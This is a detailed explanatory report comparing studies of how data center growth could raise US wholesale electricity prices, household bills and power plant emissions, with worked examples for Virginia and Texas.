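Cheap gas makes the power system cleaner before data centers expand, but it also makes their growth more polluting. For example, in a hypothetical region that uses 10 TWh of electricity a year, gas plants can generate 10 TWh and coal plants 5 TWh. The gas plants emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh and the coal plants 1 tonne, which is roughly realistic.

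If gas power is cheaper than coal power, the gas plants supply all 10 TWh and emit 4 million tonnes. Data centers then add 2 TWh of demand. The gas plants are already at their limit, so coal plants supply the extra power, and emissions rise 50% to 6 million tonnes.

If gas power is more expensive than coal power, the coal plants already run at full capacity and the gas plants supply the other 5 TWh. The region then emits 7 million tonnes before any data centers arrive. Expensive gas also makes new wind and solar farms more competitive. If they supply half of the added 2 TWh and gas plants supply the rest, emissions rise by about 6%, to 7.4 million tonnes.

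The region with cheap gas has a far larger percentage increase but lower total emissions. The abstract compares only the emissions before data center growth and the amounts that data centers add, so it is unclear whether the national totals follow the same order.

Prices can behave the same way. Where gas power costs $25 per MWh and coal power costs $35, the price rises by 40% when the coal plants start. Where gas power costs $45, gas plants set the price before and after, so it barely moves. Cheap gas may therefore explain some of the study's largest percentage increases, although electricity would still cost less than with expensive gas. Johnson said in the release that costs and emissions rise substantially whatever gas and new gas plants cost.

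The gas price is an input to the planning problem, so using more gas to power data centers doesn't raise its price in the model. In reality, a large increase in demand for gas could raise both its price and the cost of electricity, including in regions with few data centers.

### Emissions

Data center and cryptocurrency growth could raise 2030 carbon dioxide emissions from US power plants up to 28% above the no-growth case. Johnson said the increase would "essentially erase a lot of" the progress the industry has made in 20 years.

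The Union of Concerned Scientists similarly estimated that data centers would add 19% to 29% to power plants' emissions by 2035, though Johnson's figure is for 2030. Carter and colleagues found that existing gas and coal plants would run more, which also suggests higher emissions in 2030.

Percentages from different studies are not always comparable, because researchers define "no growth" differently. In the MIT CEEPR paper, it means data centers keep their 2022 share of electricity demand, so they grow as fast as the rest of the grid. Johnson and his colleagues compare their results with a future where data centers do not grow at all. Other things equal, their definition gives a larger increase.

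### Would it help to spread data centers out?

Spreading data centers across the country would reduce the price increase in Virginia but have little effect on the national average, because data centers would use the same total amount of electricity and other regions would have to generate more of it.

In a hypothetical example, two regions each use 100 TWh a year at $40 per MWh, and every 10 TWh of new demand in a region raises its price by $4. If companies put 30 TWh of data centers in one region, the price there rises by $12, or 30%, and the other region's price stays the same. If they split the data centers evenly, both prices rise by $6, or 15%. Splitting them halves the largest regional increase, but the average increase for existing customers is $6 in both cases.

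This happens because each addition of data centers raises the price by the same amount. If each addition raised it more than the last, crowding data centers into one region would also raise the national average. The small national effect in the study suggests that the model's regions can absorb concentrated demand without steep price increases, perhaps because the model can add power plants and transmission lines. The real grid may handle concentrated demand less well. The model leaves out bottlenecks within regions, and relieving them is one of the main ways spreading data centers out could help. The real benefit to the national average could therefore be larger than the modeled one.

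Johnson said that if data centers were more widely distributed, "Virginia won't be hit as hard" but prices would still rise for everyone. Even if the average stayed the same, some of the cost would shift from Richmond households to those in states that would otherwise have few data centers.

TechRadar adds that spreading data centers evenly would increase total emissions. This claim is not in the study's abstract, and TechRadar misread the study's fuel shares, so it may be unreliable. It is plausible, though, because an even distribution would put some data centers in regions that depend on coal.

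In 2025 Carnegie Mellon University recommended encouraging companies to build data centers in regions rich in renewable energy rather than those that depend on fossil fuels. This could reduce both emissions and Virginia's electricity prices if new wind and solar farms supply the power. But Wade and colleagues note that developers also look for fast fiber-optic connections and water for cooling, and northern Virginia's existing network of data centers makes it hard to leave.

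### Which assumptions produce 57%, 29% and 6%?

The 57% increase very probably comes from a scenario in which data centers cluster in Virginia and the federal incentives remain repealed. Spreading data centers out reduces regional spikes, and restoring the incentives reduces the cost of data center growth, so either change should lower the maximum. The scenario's gas price is harder to guess, because expensive gas also raises prices in the case without data center growth.

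The 29% figure probably also comes from a scenario without incentives. The location of data centers should matter little to this figure, since location hardly affects the national average. The 29% and 57% figures could come from the same scenario or different ones.

The 6% figure is the most uncertain. It could result from restored incentives, a low forecast of data center demand, or expensive gas, which would make prices high even without data center growth. The midpoint of 6% and 29% is not a reliable national estimate, because the researchers do not say in the abstract how likely each scenario is, and several scenarios may lie near one end of the range.

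### Why did the estimates change after June 2025?

The team's largest price estimates more than doubled within a year, while its emissions estimate hardly changed.

| | June 2025 white paper | May 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| National increase in wholesale prices | 8% | 6% to 29% |
| Largest regional increase | More than 25%, in Central and Northern Virginia | Up to 57%, in Virginia |
| Increase in power plants' CO2 | 30% | Up to 28% |
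| Federal incentives for renewables | In force | Absent in some scenarios, restored in others |
| Main source of added power in Texas | Wind | Natural gas |

The estimates differ partly in how they were reported. The 8% came from one set of assumptions, while the 2026 team reported the lowest and highest results from several, and 8% is within that range. But the repeal of the tax credits and higher demand also raised the upper figures.

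Assumed demand for 2030 rises from 9% of US electricity in the white paper to as much as 20%, but the increase is probably smaller than it appears because the team's 2025 growth curve implies more than 9%. Data centers used about 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. Following the curve from there gives about 555 TWh in 2030, roughly 10% of the total implied by Smith and colleagues' forecast, without counting cryptocurrency. The highest demand scenario may therefore be less than twice the 2025 assumption.

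The published summaries don't contain enough information to separate the effect of demand from that of the tax credits. To do that, the researchers would have to run the 2026 model with the 2025 demand, then restore the credits, and measure how much the difference shrank at each step. Updated costs for gas and new power plants could also explain some of the change.

The emissions increase did not grow without the tax credits, probably because their repeal also raises emissions in the no-growth case, so the same added pollution is a smaller percentage increase. This result is surprising because less wind and solar power should mean more pollution, and Evolved Energy Research had warned that the 30% estimate might be too low without the credits.

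In 2025, Wade and colleagues estimated that data centers and mines would add 275 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as France emits. If that was a 30% increase, power plants would have emitted about 920 million tonnes in the no-growth case. If repealing the credits raised that amount to 1,100 million tonnes, a 28% increase would add 308 million tonnes, more than the 2025 estimate despite the lower percentage.

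## How much would a household bill rise if wholesale prices rose 57%?

On a monthly bill of about $165, a 57% rise in wholesale prices would probably add $20 to $40 if the household paid the full increase. The increase could be much smaller for a household whose utility owns its power plants. Neither estimate includes the cost of new power lines. ConsumerAffairs treated the 57% as a rise in the bill itself, which would add $94.

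### The basic calculation

Wholesale prices affect only the part of a bill that pays for generating electricity, so a simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{percentage change in bill} = g \times p \times w$$

Here *g* is generation's share of the bill, *p* is the share of a change in wholesale cost that reaches customers' retail rates (the pass-through), and *w* is the percentage change in the wholesale price.

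A home that uses 900 kWh a month and pays 18.31 cents per kWh, the national average for July 2026, has a monthly bill of $164.79. That usage is close to average: EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* (2024) gives 899 kWh a month for 2022, and EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill* gives 863 kWh. The average rate fell to 18.16 cents in August, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), which would lower the bill by $1.35. These rates already include fixed monthly charges, because EIA calculates them by dividing utilities' revenue from households by the electricity they sell to households.

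If generation makes up 40% of the bill and the utility passes on the whole increase, a 57% rise in the wholesale price raises the bill by about 23% (0.40 × 57%). Estimates of generation's share are higher. Kay and colleagues, citing EIA, put energy costs at roughly half of the retail price. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, attributes 58% of electricity costs to generation, 13% to transmission and 29% to distribution.

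| Rise in wholesale price | Generation is 40% of the bill | 50% | 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% (highest region) | 23%, or $38 | 29%, or $47 | 33%, or $54 |
| 29% (high national average) | 12%, or $19 | 15%, or $24 | 17%, or $28 |
| 6% (low national average) | 2%, or $4 | 3%, or $5 | 3%, or $6 |

For households, 40% is probably closer than 50%. Homes pay more per kWh than factories, mainly because distributing power to them costs more. EIA's *Factors affecting electricity prices* gives a 2025 average of 13.63 cents across all customers and 17.30 cents for homes. If generation accounts for half of the 13.63 cents, it costs about 6.8 cents, which is 39% of what homes pay. (Homes may cost a little more than average to supply, since they use a lot of power on hot afternoons when it is expensive.)

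### Why the simple estimate may be too high

Forty percent of 18.31 cents is 7.3 cents per kWh, or $73 per MWh. Wholesale prices are often well below that. The generation part of a bill can also cover capacity payments, a retail supplier's overhead and profit, and the cost of building plants the utility owns. Those costs would not necessarily rise by 57% if the locational marginal price (LMP) did.

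Working in dollars is safer. If the wholesale price would have been $40 per MWh without data center growth, a 57% increase is $22.80 per MWh, or 2.28 cents per kWh. That adds about $21 to the 900 kWh bill, or 12%. If the price would have been $60 per MWh, the same percentage increase adds $31, or 19%.

The abstract of the 57% study gives percentages but no dollar prices, so the right starting price is uncertain. The model's prices may include some construction costs that real customers pay through the capacity price. If so, the model's prices are higher than market energy prices, and the estimated bill increase moves back toward $38.

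The same wholesale increase would raise some households' bills more than others. In EIA's 2024 figures, the average home in Washington state used 955 kWh a month and paid $113.68, while the average California home used 503 kWh and paid $160.86. An extra 2.28 cents per kWh would add about $22 a month (19%) to the Washington bill and about $11 (7%) to the California bill.

Today's bill is only a stand-in for a 2030 bill without data center growth, because rates will also change for other reasons by then. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts an average residential rate of 18.7 cents in 2027, up from 17.2 cents in 2025.

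### How much of the increase do customers pay?

A utility that buys all its power on the market eventually passes on nearly all of a lasting price increase, while one that owns its plants passes on only the rise in its average cost. In the earlier example where data centers pushed the LMP from $40 to $60, the average running cost rose by about $2.60, or 13% of the increase in the LMP. If a utility passes on 13% of the increase and generation makes up 40% of the bill, a 57% rise in the wholesale price adds about 3%, or $5, to the bill.

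That 13% comes from one hypothetical set of power plants. A utility that has to build new plants to supply data centers also charges customers for the construction, so its average cost could rise further.

Where utilities buy power on the market, much of the extra money they pay goes to the owners of power plants whose own costs have not changed. Kay and colleagues used their dispatch model to estimate this effect for existing data centers. In one of their middle scenarios, data centers increased the gap between wholesale payments and running costs by $5.6 billion in organized markets between 2021 and the third quarter of 2025. The gap grew by $7.0 billion outside those markets, but that figure is mostly theoretical because few customers there pay the modeled price. The researchers expect cost-based regulation to return that money to customers eventually.

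Contracts delay the effect of higher wholesale prices on household bills. Most households pay a rate that reflects the average cost of power over a season, not its price each hour. EIA notes that the generation part of retail prices usually lags behind changes in fuel prices, by an amount that depends on the contract. Suppose a supplier buys power under three-year contracts and replaces a third of them each year. If a lasting increase would eventually add $38 to the monthly bill, customers would pay about $13 more per month after the first round of new contracts and $25 more after the second.

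Kay and colleagues skip this process by assuming that customers pay the full increase within a year, which they say mainly affects the timing. They then halve the percentage change in the wholesale price to get the percentage change in the retail price, as in the 50% column above. Since electricity starts at only 1.27% of consumer spending in their calculation, the increase adds only about 0.12 percentage points to inflation in 2028 in their central scenario. It adds about 0.6 points if companies build every proposed data center and run them all at full power all year, which the researchers consider highly implausible.

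### What this means in Virginia

Many Virginia households are customers of Dominion, which both owns plants and trades in PJM. When PJM's price rises, Dominion pays more for the power its customers use and earns more from the power its plants sell. If regulators credit those earnings to customers, they largely offset the higher cost, except on the power customers use beyond what Dominion generates, for which they pay the market price.

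In their middle scenarios, Kay and colleagues estimate that data centers have already added about $5 per MWh, or more than 10%, to the wholesale price in the region covering Virginia and the Carolinas, so the price without them was below $50. A 57% increase on a rough starting price of $50 is $28.50 per MWh, which would add about $26 to a 900 kWh bill if it were passed through in full. If Dominion bought 40% of its power and the 13% from the earlier example applied to the rest, pass-through would be about 48% and the bill would rise by $12. If it bought 70%, the bill would rise by $19.

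The purchase shares are invented, but they illustrate a risk that the 57% figure alone doesn't show. If data centers open faster than Dominion can build power plants, Dominion has to buy more of its power on the wholesale market. This raises the market price, and more of each household's electricity is bought at that price.

Average revenue per kWh in Virginia rose 26.3% in the year to February 2026, according to EIA data reported by Facilities Dive (2026). That increase is a poor check on this calculation because it covers businesses as well as homes and reflects every cost in the bill, including fuel and power lines.

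### What a wholesale price leaves out

According to the American Public Power Association, transmission and distribution account for 42% of electricity costs, or about $69 of a $165 bill. The locational marginal price (LMP) excludes these costs, including those of the substations and lines that connect new data centers. They were rising before most of the planned data centers existed. EIA found that utilities' spending on distribution has overtaken their spending on either transmission or production.

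Kay and colleagues point out that data centers could raise or lower these charges. Suppose a utility spends $600 million a year on its wires and sells 10 TWh of electricity, so the wires cost customers 6 cents per kWh. Data centers then buy another 2 TWh. If the existing wires can carry the extra electricity, the utility spreads the same $600 million over 12 TWh and the charge falls to 5 cents. If the data centers require another $200 million a year of equipment, the charge rises to 6.7 cents. The charge would stay at 6 cents if the added equipment cost $120 million a year.

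This assumes everyone pays the same charge per kWh. In practice, regulators divide these costs between groups of customers, and some now use large-load tariffs to assign more of them to data centers.

### A Texas estimate that includes transmission

Researchers at Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a federal energy laboratory, estimated both wholesale and transmission costs for Texas in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, November 2026). In their main case, data centers would add 1.64 cents per kWh to household electricity costs, or about $15 a month for a home using 900 kWh.

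The researchers started with 371 announced data center projects in ERCOT's territory, with a combined capacity of 38.9 GW by 2030. About 8 GW of that is already operating. They assumed that the data centers would draw 33 to 38 GW around the clock. ERCOT's existing demand ranged from 35 to 85 GW during the two weeks around its 2023 summer peak.

A capacity expansion model then calculated the cheapest set of new plants, batteries and transmission lines to supply them. The model covered May through October in three-hour steps, and the researchers ran it with the weather of each year from 2019 to 2023. In the main case, which uses 2023 weather and allows new gas capacity only where gas plants already exist, data centers raise the average wholesale price from $26.43 to $37.67 per MWh. This rise of 1.124 cents per kWh is 68% of the total increase.

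This result is well below the simple estimate. With a 43% rise in the wholesale price and a 40% generation share, the formula gives a 17% increase in the $165 bill, or $28. Calculated in dollars, the increase is only $10, because a wholesale price of $26.43 per MWh is only 2.6 cents of the 18.31-cent rate per kWh.

To estimate the transmission cost, the researchers used a synthetic grid with 5,344 lines and transformers that resembles the Texas network without copying its equipment. They removed the lines and transformers one at a time, a standard reliability test, to find which others the added demand would overload. Upgrading 519 lines and transformers would cost $32.42 billion, or $2.719 billion a year over 40 years at 8% interest.

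Texas divides transmission costs according to customers' demand at the system's highest peak in each of four summer months. The charge per MWh is therefore

$$A = \frac{C}{P} \times \frac{\phi}{8{,}760}$$

where *C* is the yearly cost, *P* is the average of the four peaks in megawatts, *φ* (phi) is a customer's demand at those peaks divided by its average demand, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The researchers assumed that a household uses twice its average at the peaks. Their results imply a *P* of about 119,000 MW, which gives $5.20 per MWh, or 0.52 cents per kWh. Data centers account for about 30% of the peak and so pay about 30% of the cost, or $0.82 billion a year.

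### Where the plants go and who shares the cost

Two changes to the main case move the household increase in opposite directions:

| Texas case, 2023 weather | Wholesale (cents/kWh) | Transmission (cents/kWh) | Total (cents/kWh) | Added to a 900 kWh bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.124 | 0.520 | 1.64 | $15 |
| New gas plants allowed beside data centers | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.92 | $8 |
| Data centers left out of the transmission cost-sharing base | 1.124 | 0.747 | 1.87 | $17 |

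In the main case, 35% of the data center demand is in places where no new gas plant can open, so the power has to come over transmission lines. If gas plants are allowed beside the data centers, the planning model adds an average of 5.4 GW of transmission capacity instead of 27.2 GW. The separate reliability test still requires $28.26 billion of upgrades, only 13% less than without those plants, because the grid must keep working when a line fails. Most of the saving for households therefore comes from lower wholesale prices.

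The saving depends on gas plants beside data centers being cheap to build. If they cost 50% more, the model again adds almost as much transmission as in the main case. The lower figure also weakens the claim in the study's title, because with local gas plants, wholesale prices account for 51% of the household increase and transmission for 49%.

When data centers are left out of the cost-sharing base, the remaining customers split the same transmission bill, and their share of the charge rises by 44%. The wholesale price and the amount of construction don't change. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires a review of the four-peak method.

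### How firm is the 1.64 cents?

The researchers changed their assumptions one at a time. Some of the resulting ranges cover the total household increase and others only one part of it:

| What changes | Part of the increase | Result (cents/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Weather year, 2019 to 2023 | Total | 1.28 to 2.26 |
| Gas price halved, or raised by half | Total | 1.11, or 1.56 |
| Household's peak demand, 1.8 to 2.5 times its average | Total | 1.59 to 1.77 |
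| Assumed cost of a power shortage, $10,000 to $50,000 per MWh | Total | 1.42 to 2.08 |
| Only 25%, 50% or 75% of the announced demand | Wholesale | 0.67, 0.71 or 0.76 |
| Data centers already operating left out | Wholesale | 0.77 |
| Prices weighted by existing customers' demand | Wholesale | 1.53 |
| ERCOT's pricing rule for scarce reserves | Wholesale | 0.81 (2023 weather), 2.34 to 2.89 (other years) |
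| Weather year, or gas plants beside data centers | Transmission | 0.44 to 0.65 |

Building a quarter of the announced data centers produces 60% of the wholesale increase. Even that much demand requires new power plants, and the price has to cover their cost. Further data centers need more plants, but at a similar cost per megawatt-hour. Companies rarely build everything they announce, so 38.9 GW is probably too high for 2030, but halving the total would cut the household increase by less than half.

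The results also depend on how the researchers treat extreme prices. ERCOT caps generators' offers at $5,000 per MWh, but the model's prices exceed that in one to three of the three-hour periods each season, when new plants earn back much of their construction cost. Zhou and colleagues left out the portion of prices above the cap. That portion averages $15.95 per MWh over the five weather years, more than the whole wholesale increase in the main case. Both cheaper and more expensive gas reduce the household increase because each changes how much of the price lies above the cap. Without the cap, the wholesale increase stays between $24 and $27 per MWh in these cases.

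The increase could exceed 1.64 cents per kWh, even though that estimate assumes that every announced project opens. The estimate leaves out the extra money ERCOT pays generators when reserves run low. When the researchers included it, the wholesale increase fell slightly with 2023 weather but was more than double the main wholesale figure in each of the other four years. Adding transmission brings the total for those four years to roughly 2.8 to 3.5 cents per kWh, or $25 to $32 a month. The main estimate also weights every hour equally, although existing customers use more power when it is expensive. Weighting by their demand raises the 1.64 cents to about 2.05 cents, or $18 a month.

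Texans with fixed-price contracts would not pay the increase right away. The researchers simulated a retail supplier that buys about 70% of its power in advance. Its average cost of power rises from $36.50 to $48.10 per MWh, and its margin falls from $42.00 to $27.50. Its chance of running out of cash rises only from 0.04% to 0.26%, so most suppliers could absorb the cost until contracts come up for renewal.

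In a test against 2021, the planning model gave an average price of $37.50 per MWh for May through October, close to the actual $37.00. It was much worse at matching individual days, with correlations of only 0.2 to 0.4, and it smooths out short price spikes. It also excludes winter, so multiplying the $15 by 12 does not give a reliable yearly cost.

The transmission estimate is less certain. The planning model adds lines costing $0.14 billion a year, while the upgrades identified in the reliability test cost $2.719 billion. The researchers did not recalculate wholesale prices with those upgrades in place, and their single round of upgrades left 68 of the 519 overloads unresolved. Zhou and colleagues describe their results as modeled effects, not forecasts of actual bills. They hold distribution charges constant, so any cost of strengthening local wires would be extra.

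## Do other forecasts agree?

Other forecasters also expect data centers to raise wholesale electricity prices. The 57% study's national estimates range from 6% to 29%, and most other forecasts are below 29%. In the latest national estimate, published in October 2026, Kay and colleagues project a 12.3% increase by 2028. Regional forecasts differ much more. Johnson and his colleagues found the steepest increase in Virginia, while the steepest in EIA's high-demand forecast is in Texas.

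### How much electricity do forecasters expect data centers to use?

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) reports that data centers used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024. In every forecast below, that share at least doubles by 2030.

| Forecaster | Share of US electricity in 2030 | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, Berkeley Lab | 11.8% (range 9.5% to 15.3%) | 649 TWh (521 to 843) |
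| EPRI | 9% to 17% | 500 to 940 TWh |
| Rhodium Group | 10% or 14% | 550 or 770 TWh |
| The 57% study | Up to 20%, including cryptocurrency mining | Up to 1,100 TWh |

The amounts in the last three rows are based on an assumed US electricity use of about 5,500 TWh in 2030, the total implied by Smith and colleagues' figures.

The 57% study's highest demand projection is about 70% above Berkeley Lab's main estimate and 30% above the lab's highest. Mining accounts for some of the difference. The researchers also finished before the lab released its update, which *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) reported on June 22, about six weeks after the study appeared. If Berkeley Lab is right, the study's highest-demand results are too high.

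But forecasters have repeatedly raised their estimates. In February, Marshall (2026) reported in *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* that EPRI's estimates were about 60% higher than two years earlier. The research firm BloombergNEF's forecast has grown even faster. In April 2025 the firm expected US data centers to need about 78 GW in 2035. It raised that to 106 GW in December and to 194 GW the following July, according to James (2026) in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. A price forecast from early 2025 may be low because its demand figures are out of date.

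Forecasters also start from different evidence. Smith and colleagues estimate how many servers and chips companies will install, then how much electricity each device and its cooling will use. Their 2030 figure is 649 TWh. It falls to 578 TWh with fewer installations and to 590 TWh with a shorter working life for AI chips, and rises to 664 TWh with more graphics chips. Heavier use of AI servers and higher idle power would add 133 TWh, more than any of these changes, so even a perfect count of the chips would leave a lot of uncertainty.

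### Why plans overstate demand

A developer that wants one data center may ask several utilities for a connection and build wherever it can get power first. Each utility lists the request, so anyone who adds up the lists counts the same data center several times. Developers also abandon projects when they can't find money, customers or equipment.

The data centers that do open rarely draw their full capacity. Suppose developers request 100 GW of connections, including 40 GW of duplicate requests. If they build 60% of the remaining capacity, 36 GW opens. If those data centers draw 60% of their capacity on average, they use about 22 GW, less than a quarter of what developers requested.

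Estimates for Texas differ widely. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly 100 GW of planned data center capacity in the state. In 2025 ERCOT forecast only 33 GW of new demand from AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines by 2031. The paper's own model assumes growth of 6 GW a year, a compromise between the figures that transmission companies report to ERCOT and ERCOT's adjusted version.

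BloombergNEF's forecast must also assume that some capacity goes unused. Data centers drawing 194 GW continuously would use about 1,700 TWh a year, or 31% of the 5,500 TWh total above, while the forecast puts their share at 20%. National electricity use will probably be higher by 2035, but it would have to reach 8,500 TWh for 1,700 TWh to be 20% of it.

### How the Dallas Fed model works

The most detailed rival to the 57% study is the Dallas Fed paper by Kay and colleagues. For 2025 their dispatch model, which cannot build plants in response to high prices, covers 3,368 generating units that burn coal, gas, oil or coke. The running cost of each unit, per megawatt-hour, is

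$$\text{running cost} = \text{heat rate} \times \text{fuel price} + \text{maintenance} + \text{pollution permits}$$

The heat rate is the amount of fuel a unit burns to produce one megawatt-hour. If a gas unit needs 7 million British thermal units (Btu) and gas costs $4 per million Btu, the fuel costs $28 per megawatt-hour. Another $3 for maintenance and permits brings the running cost to $31.

Coal units cost an average of $31 per MWh to run in 2025, gas units $47 and oil units $356. A region's electricity price therefore rises slowly while coal and gas units can meet demand, but very steeply once the region needs oil units.

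The researchers first subtract the power that wind, solar, nuclear and hydroelectric plants supply. They then take some of the other units out of service, partly at random to simulate breakdowns, and calculate the price from the rest, with and without the data centers' demand. The model's results had a correlation with real generation of 0.63 for individual hours and 0.86 for each unit's yearly total, so it predicts long-term averages better than particular hours.

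To allow for the missing data on how much of their capacity data centers use, the researchers tried four demand profiles:

| Profile | What data centers draw |
|---|---|
| High | Full capacity in every hour |
| Mid-range | Full capacity for centers that train AI models, and an industry-average share of capacity for the others, around the clock |
| Mid-range peak | The same daily total, but centers that don't train AI use their share in a block of hours around 1 p.m. |
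| Low | Half the mid-range amount in every hour |

The researchers prefer the mid-range peak profile, although most data centers run day and night. In the forecast for 2026 to 2028, prices are noticeably higher with this profile than with the flat one, so the preferred estimate may be somewhat too high.

### What the first versions found

In March 2026, Kay and colleagues estimated that data centers had already raised wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6% nationally. The increase was about $0.50 to $2.00 per MWh by the third quarter of 2025. It had been larger in the summer of 2022, at $1 to $5 per MWh, even though there were fewer data centers, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made natural gas expensive and gas-fired plants often set the wholesale price.

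The effect also varied by region. In the mid-range scenarios, data centers added about $4 per MWh in the Pacific Northwest and $5 in Virginia and the Carolinas. Texas had more data centers than any region except Virginia and the Carolinas, but they added less than $1, which the researchers attribute to how quickly the state builds new supply. In California the increase was below $0.75 even in the high scenario, so data centers account for very little of the state's high electricity rates.

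For 2026 through 2028, the researchers combined a demand forecast from before the AI boom with the planned data centers in their database. They took future power plants and closures from EIA data. Because developers will cancel some projects and generate their own power at others, they cut planned data center capacity by 40% in the two mid-range scenarios. The low scenario includes half as much planned capacity as the mid-range scenarios.

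Wholesale prices then rise about 20% by 2028 with moderate construction, or about 50% if every data center opens on time and runs at full power. In the 50% scenario, which the researchers consider highly improbable, the available plants cannot meet demand during many hours. Even in the low scenario, data centers add close to $10 per MWh in some months.

The forecasts also depend on which plants open and close:

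- If developers build no new wind farms and only a quarter or half of the planned solar farms, data centers raise generation costs by much more, because coal and gas units have to supply the difference.
- If owners keep open the coal plants they plan to close, prices in 2028 are significantly lower. Most of that benefit goes to a few markets, including parts of the upper Midwest and upstate New York.

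The emissions results are close to the 57% study team's. In the mid-range scenarios, data centers add more than 20 million tons of carbon dioxide a month by 2028. Wade and colleagues' 2025 estimate for 2030 comes to about 23 million tonnes a month, although they counted only growth in data centers and mining.

### Why the Dallas Fed figures changed in October

In the October revision, Kay and colleagues estimate that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally and 15.0% in northern Virginia by 2025. In their preferred scenario, the national increase reaches 12.3% by 2028. The estimate for existing data centers is higher than in the earlier version, but the forecast is down from 20%.

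The biggest visible change from the earlier versions is that regions can now trade power. Previously, each region had to supply its data centers' added demand from its own plants. The new model has 23 regional markets connected by lines of limited capacity, so a region short of power can import some instead of starting its most expensive units. Trade should matter most in 2028, when the fastest-growing regions have the least capacity to spare, so it probably explains much of the drop from 20% to 12.3%. It also raises prices in regions with few data centers, because their plants now help supply the others.

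Trade between regions probably doesn't explain why the 2025 figure rose, because the national average effect fell when Kay and colleagues merged neighboring regions into larger markets in April. The new figure of 6.9% is above the top of the earlier range. There were more data centers in 2025 than in the preceding years, which may explain some of the increase, but the researchers probably changed other inputs or methods too.

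The researchers also changed their estimate of who receives the extra money. In the April version, they estimated that data centers raised payments to coal, gas and oil plants by $34.4 billion from 2021 through the third quarter of 2025. Of that, $21.8 billion covered fuel and other running costs, and the other 37% was extra margin for the plants' owners. In October, they put that margin at roughly half of the extra payments.

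The 12.3% has to be adjusted for comparison with the 57% study because Kay and colleagues compare 2028 with a grid that has no data centers, while Johnson and his colleagues use a baseline that leaves out only data center growth. If existing data centers had already raised prices by 6.9%, later growth would add about 5% by 2028 (1.123 / 1.069 ≈ 1.05). That is slightly below the 6% to 29% range, although data centers would have two more years to grow before 2030.

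### Will Texas or Virginia have the steepest increase?

In EIA's high-demand case, wholesale prices at ERCOT's North hub, a trading point for northern Texas, are nearly 79% above the agency's main forecast by 2027. Construction Owners' *Data Centers May Spike Texas Power Prices* puts the main forecast at $47.39 per MWh, so the higher price would be about $85. In the same case, prices rise only about 4% in PJM, 4.4% in New York and 5.3% in New England.

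Construction Owners attributes the small increase in PJM to its connections with other grids and its larger mix of coal and gas plants. Market design probably matters too. When power is scarce in Texas, generators earn extra money mainly through higher energy prices. In PJM they also receive a capacity price, which a forecast of energy prices doesn't include. The 4% figure covers all of PJM, so it could hide a much larger increase in Virginia.

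EIA's percentages are hard to compare with the others because its baseline is the agency's main forecast, which already includes growth in data centers. The 79% is therefore the effect of demand growing faster than expected. A comparison with no data center growth would probably give a larger increase.

Zhou and colleagues found a smaller increase in Texas, 43% by 2030, even though they counted 38.9 GW of data centers. Their model allows more time to add power plants and transmission lines, while in EIA's case the extra demand arrives by 2027. This also fits the Dallas Fed's finding that data centers hardly affected the price in the past, when Texas built new supply quickly.

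Crosier and colleagues use a much simpler model of Texas to show how the price depends on the pace of construction. The price settles where demand equals supply:

$$I_t F_1(P_t) + X_t F_2(P_t) = S_t$$

*I* and *X* are the amounts of electricity that ordinary customers and data centers, respectively, would use at $30 per MWh. *S* is the available supply and *P* is the price. *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the fractions of *I* and *X* that the two groups use at price *P*. At $50, for example, ordinary customers use 50% as much as they would at $30, while data centers use 69%.

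The model starts in 2025 with 55 GW of ordinary demand, 8 GW of data centers and just enough supply for both. Ordinary demand grows 3% a year and data centers add 6 GW a year. With the researchers' formulas, the price in 2031 works out as follows:

| New supply each year | Wholesale price in 2031 |
|---|---|
| None | About $50 per MWh |
| 3 GW | About $42 |
| 6 GW | About $35 |
| 9 GW | About $27 |
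| 12 GW | About $20 |

Texas would need nearly 8 GW of new supply a year to keep the price at $30. With none, the price would roughly double to $60 in ten years. Data centers would cause only part of that increase, because growth in ordinary demand alone would bring the price to about $40.

These prices are illustrations more than forecasts. A $20 per MWh increase in the wholesale price is only 2 cents per kWh, and households and businesses would not halve their electricity use because of it. If they cut back less than the model assumes and supply is fixed, prices would rise much higher or there would be blackouts.

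### What each forecast measures

| Forecast | Price or cost | Place and year | Compared with | Increase | Can new plants respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 57% study | Wholesale | US, 2030 | No data center growth | 6% to 29%; up to 57% in one region | Yes |
| Kay and colleagues, March | Wholesale | US, 2028 | No data centers | About 20% or 50% | No |
| Kay and colleagues, October | Wholesale | US, 2028 | No data centers | 12.3% | No |
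| EIA, high demand | Wholesale | Northern Texas, 2027 | EIA's main forecast | Nearly 79% | Probably very little by 2027 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Wholesale | Texas, May to October 2030 | The grid without 38.9 GW of data centers | 43% | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Household cost | Texas, May to October 2030 | The grid without 38.9 GW of data centers | 1.64 cents per kWh | Yes |
| Crosier and colleagues, no new supply | Wholesale | Texas, after ten years | Starting price | About 100%, partly from other demand | No |
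| EIA, main forecast | Residential retail rate | US, 2027 | 2025 | About 9%, from all causes | Probably very little by 2027 |

### Why fixed supply usually gives larger increases

When a model can't add plants in response to demand, data centers have to use more expensive existing ones. Fixed supply can also make the price without data centers too low. Suppose developers are building plants because they expect data centers to need them, and a dispatch model includes those plants in its cases with and without data centers. The price might then be $30 per MWh without data centers, because the region has a surplus, and $42 with them, an increase of 40%.

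Without data centers, a capacity expansion model leaves out the plants that only they would need, so the price might be $35. With data centers, the model adds more plants than developers had planned, and the price might be $40, an increase of only 14%.

Kay and colleagues tested the first part of this problem in April. They assumed that a quarter of new supply would not have opened without data centers, and removed it from the case without them. Under that assumption, their main estimate was about 10% too high by late 2028, so a 20% increase would become roughly 18%. But the test didn't allow additional plants to open in response to high prices.

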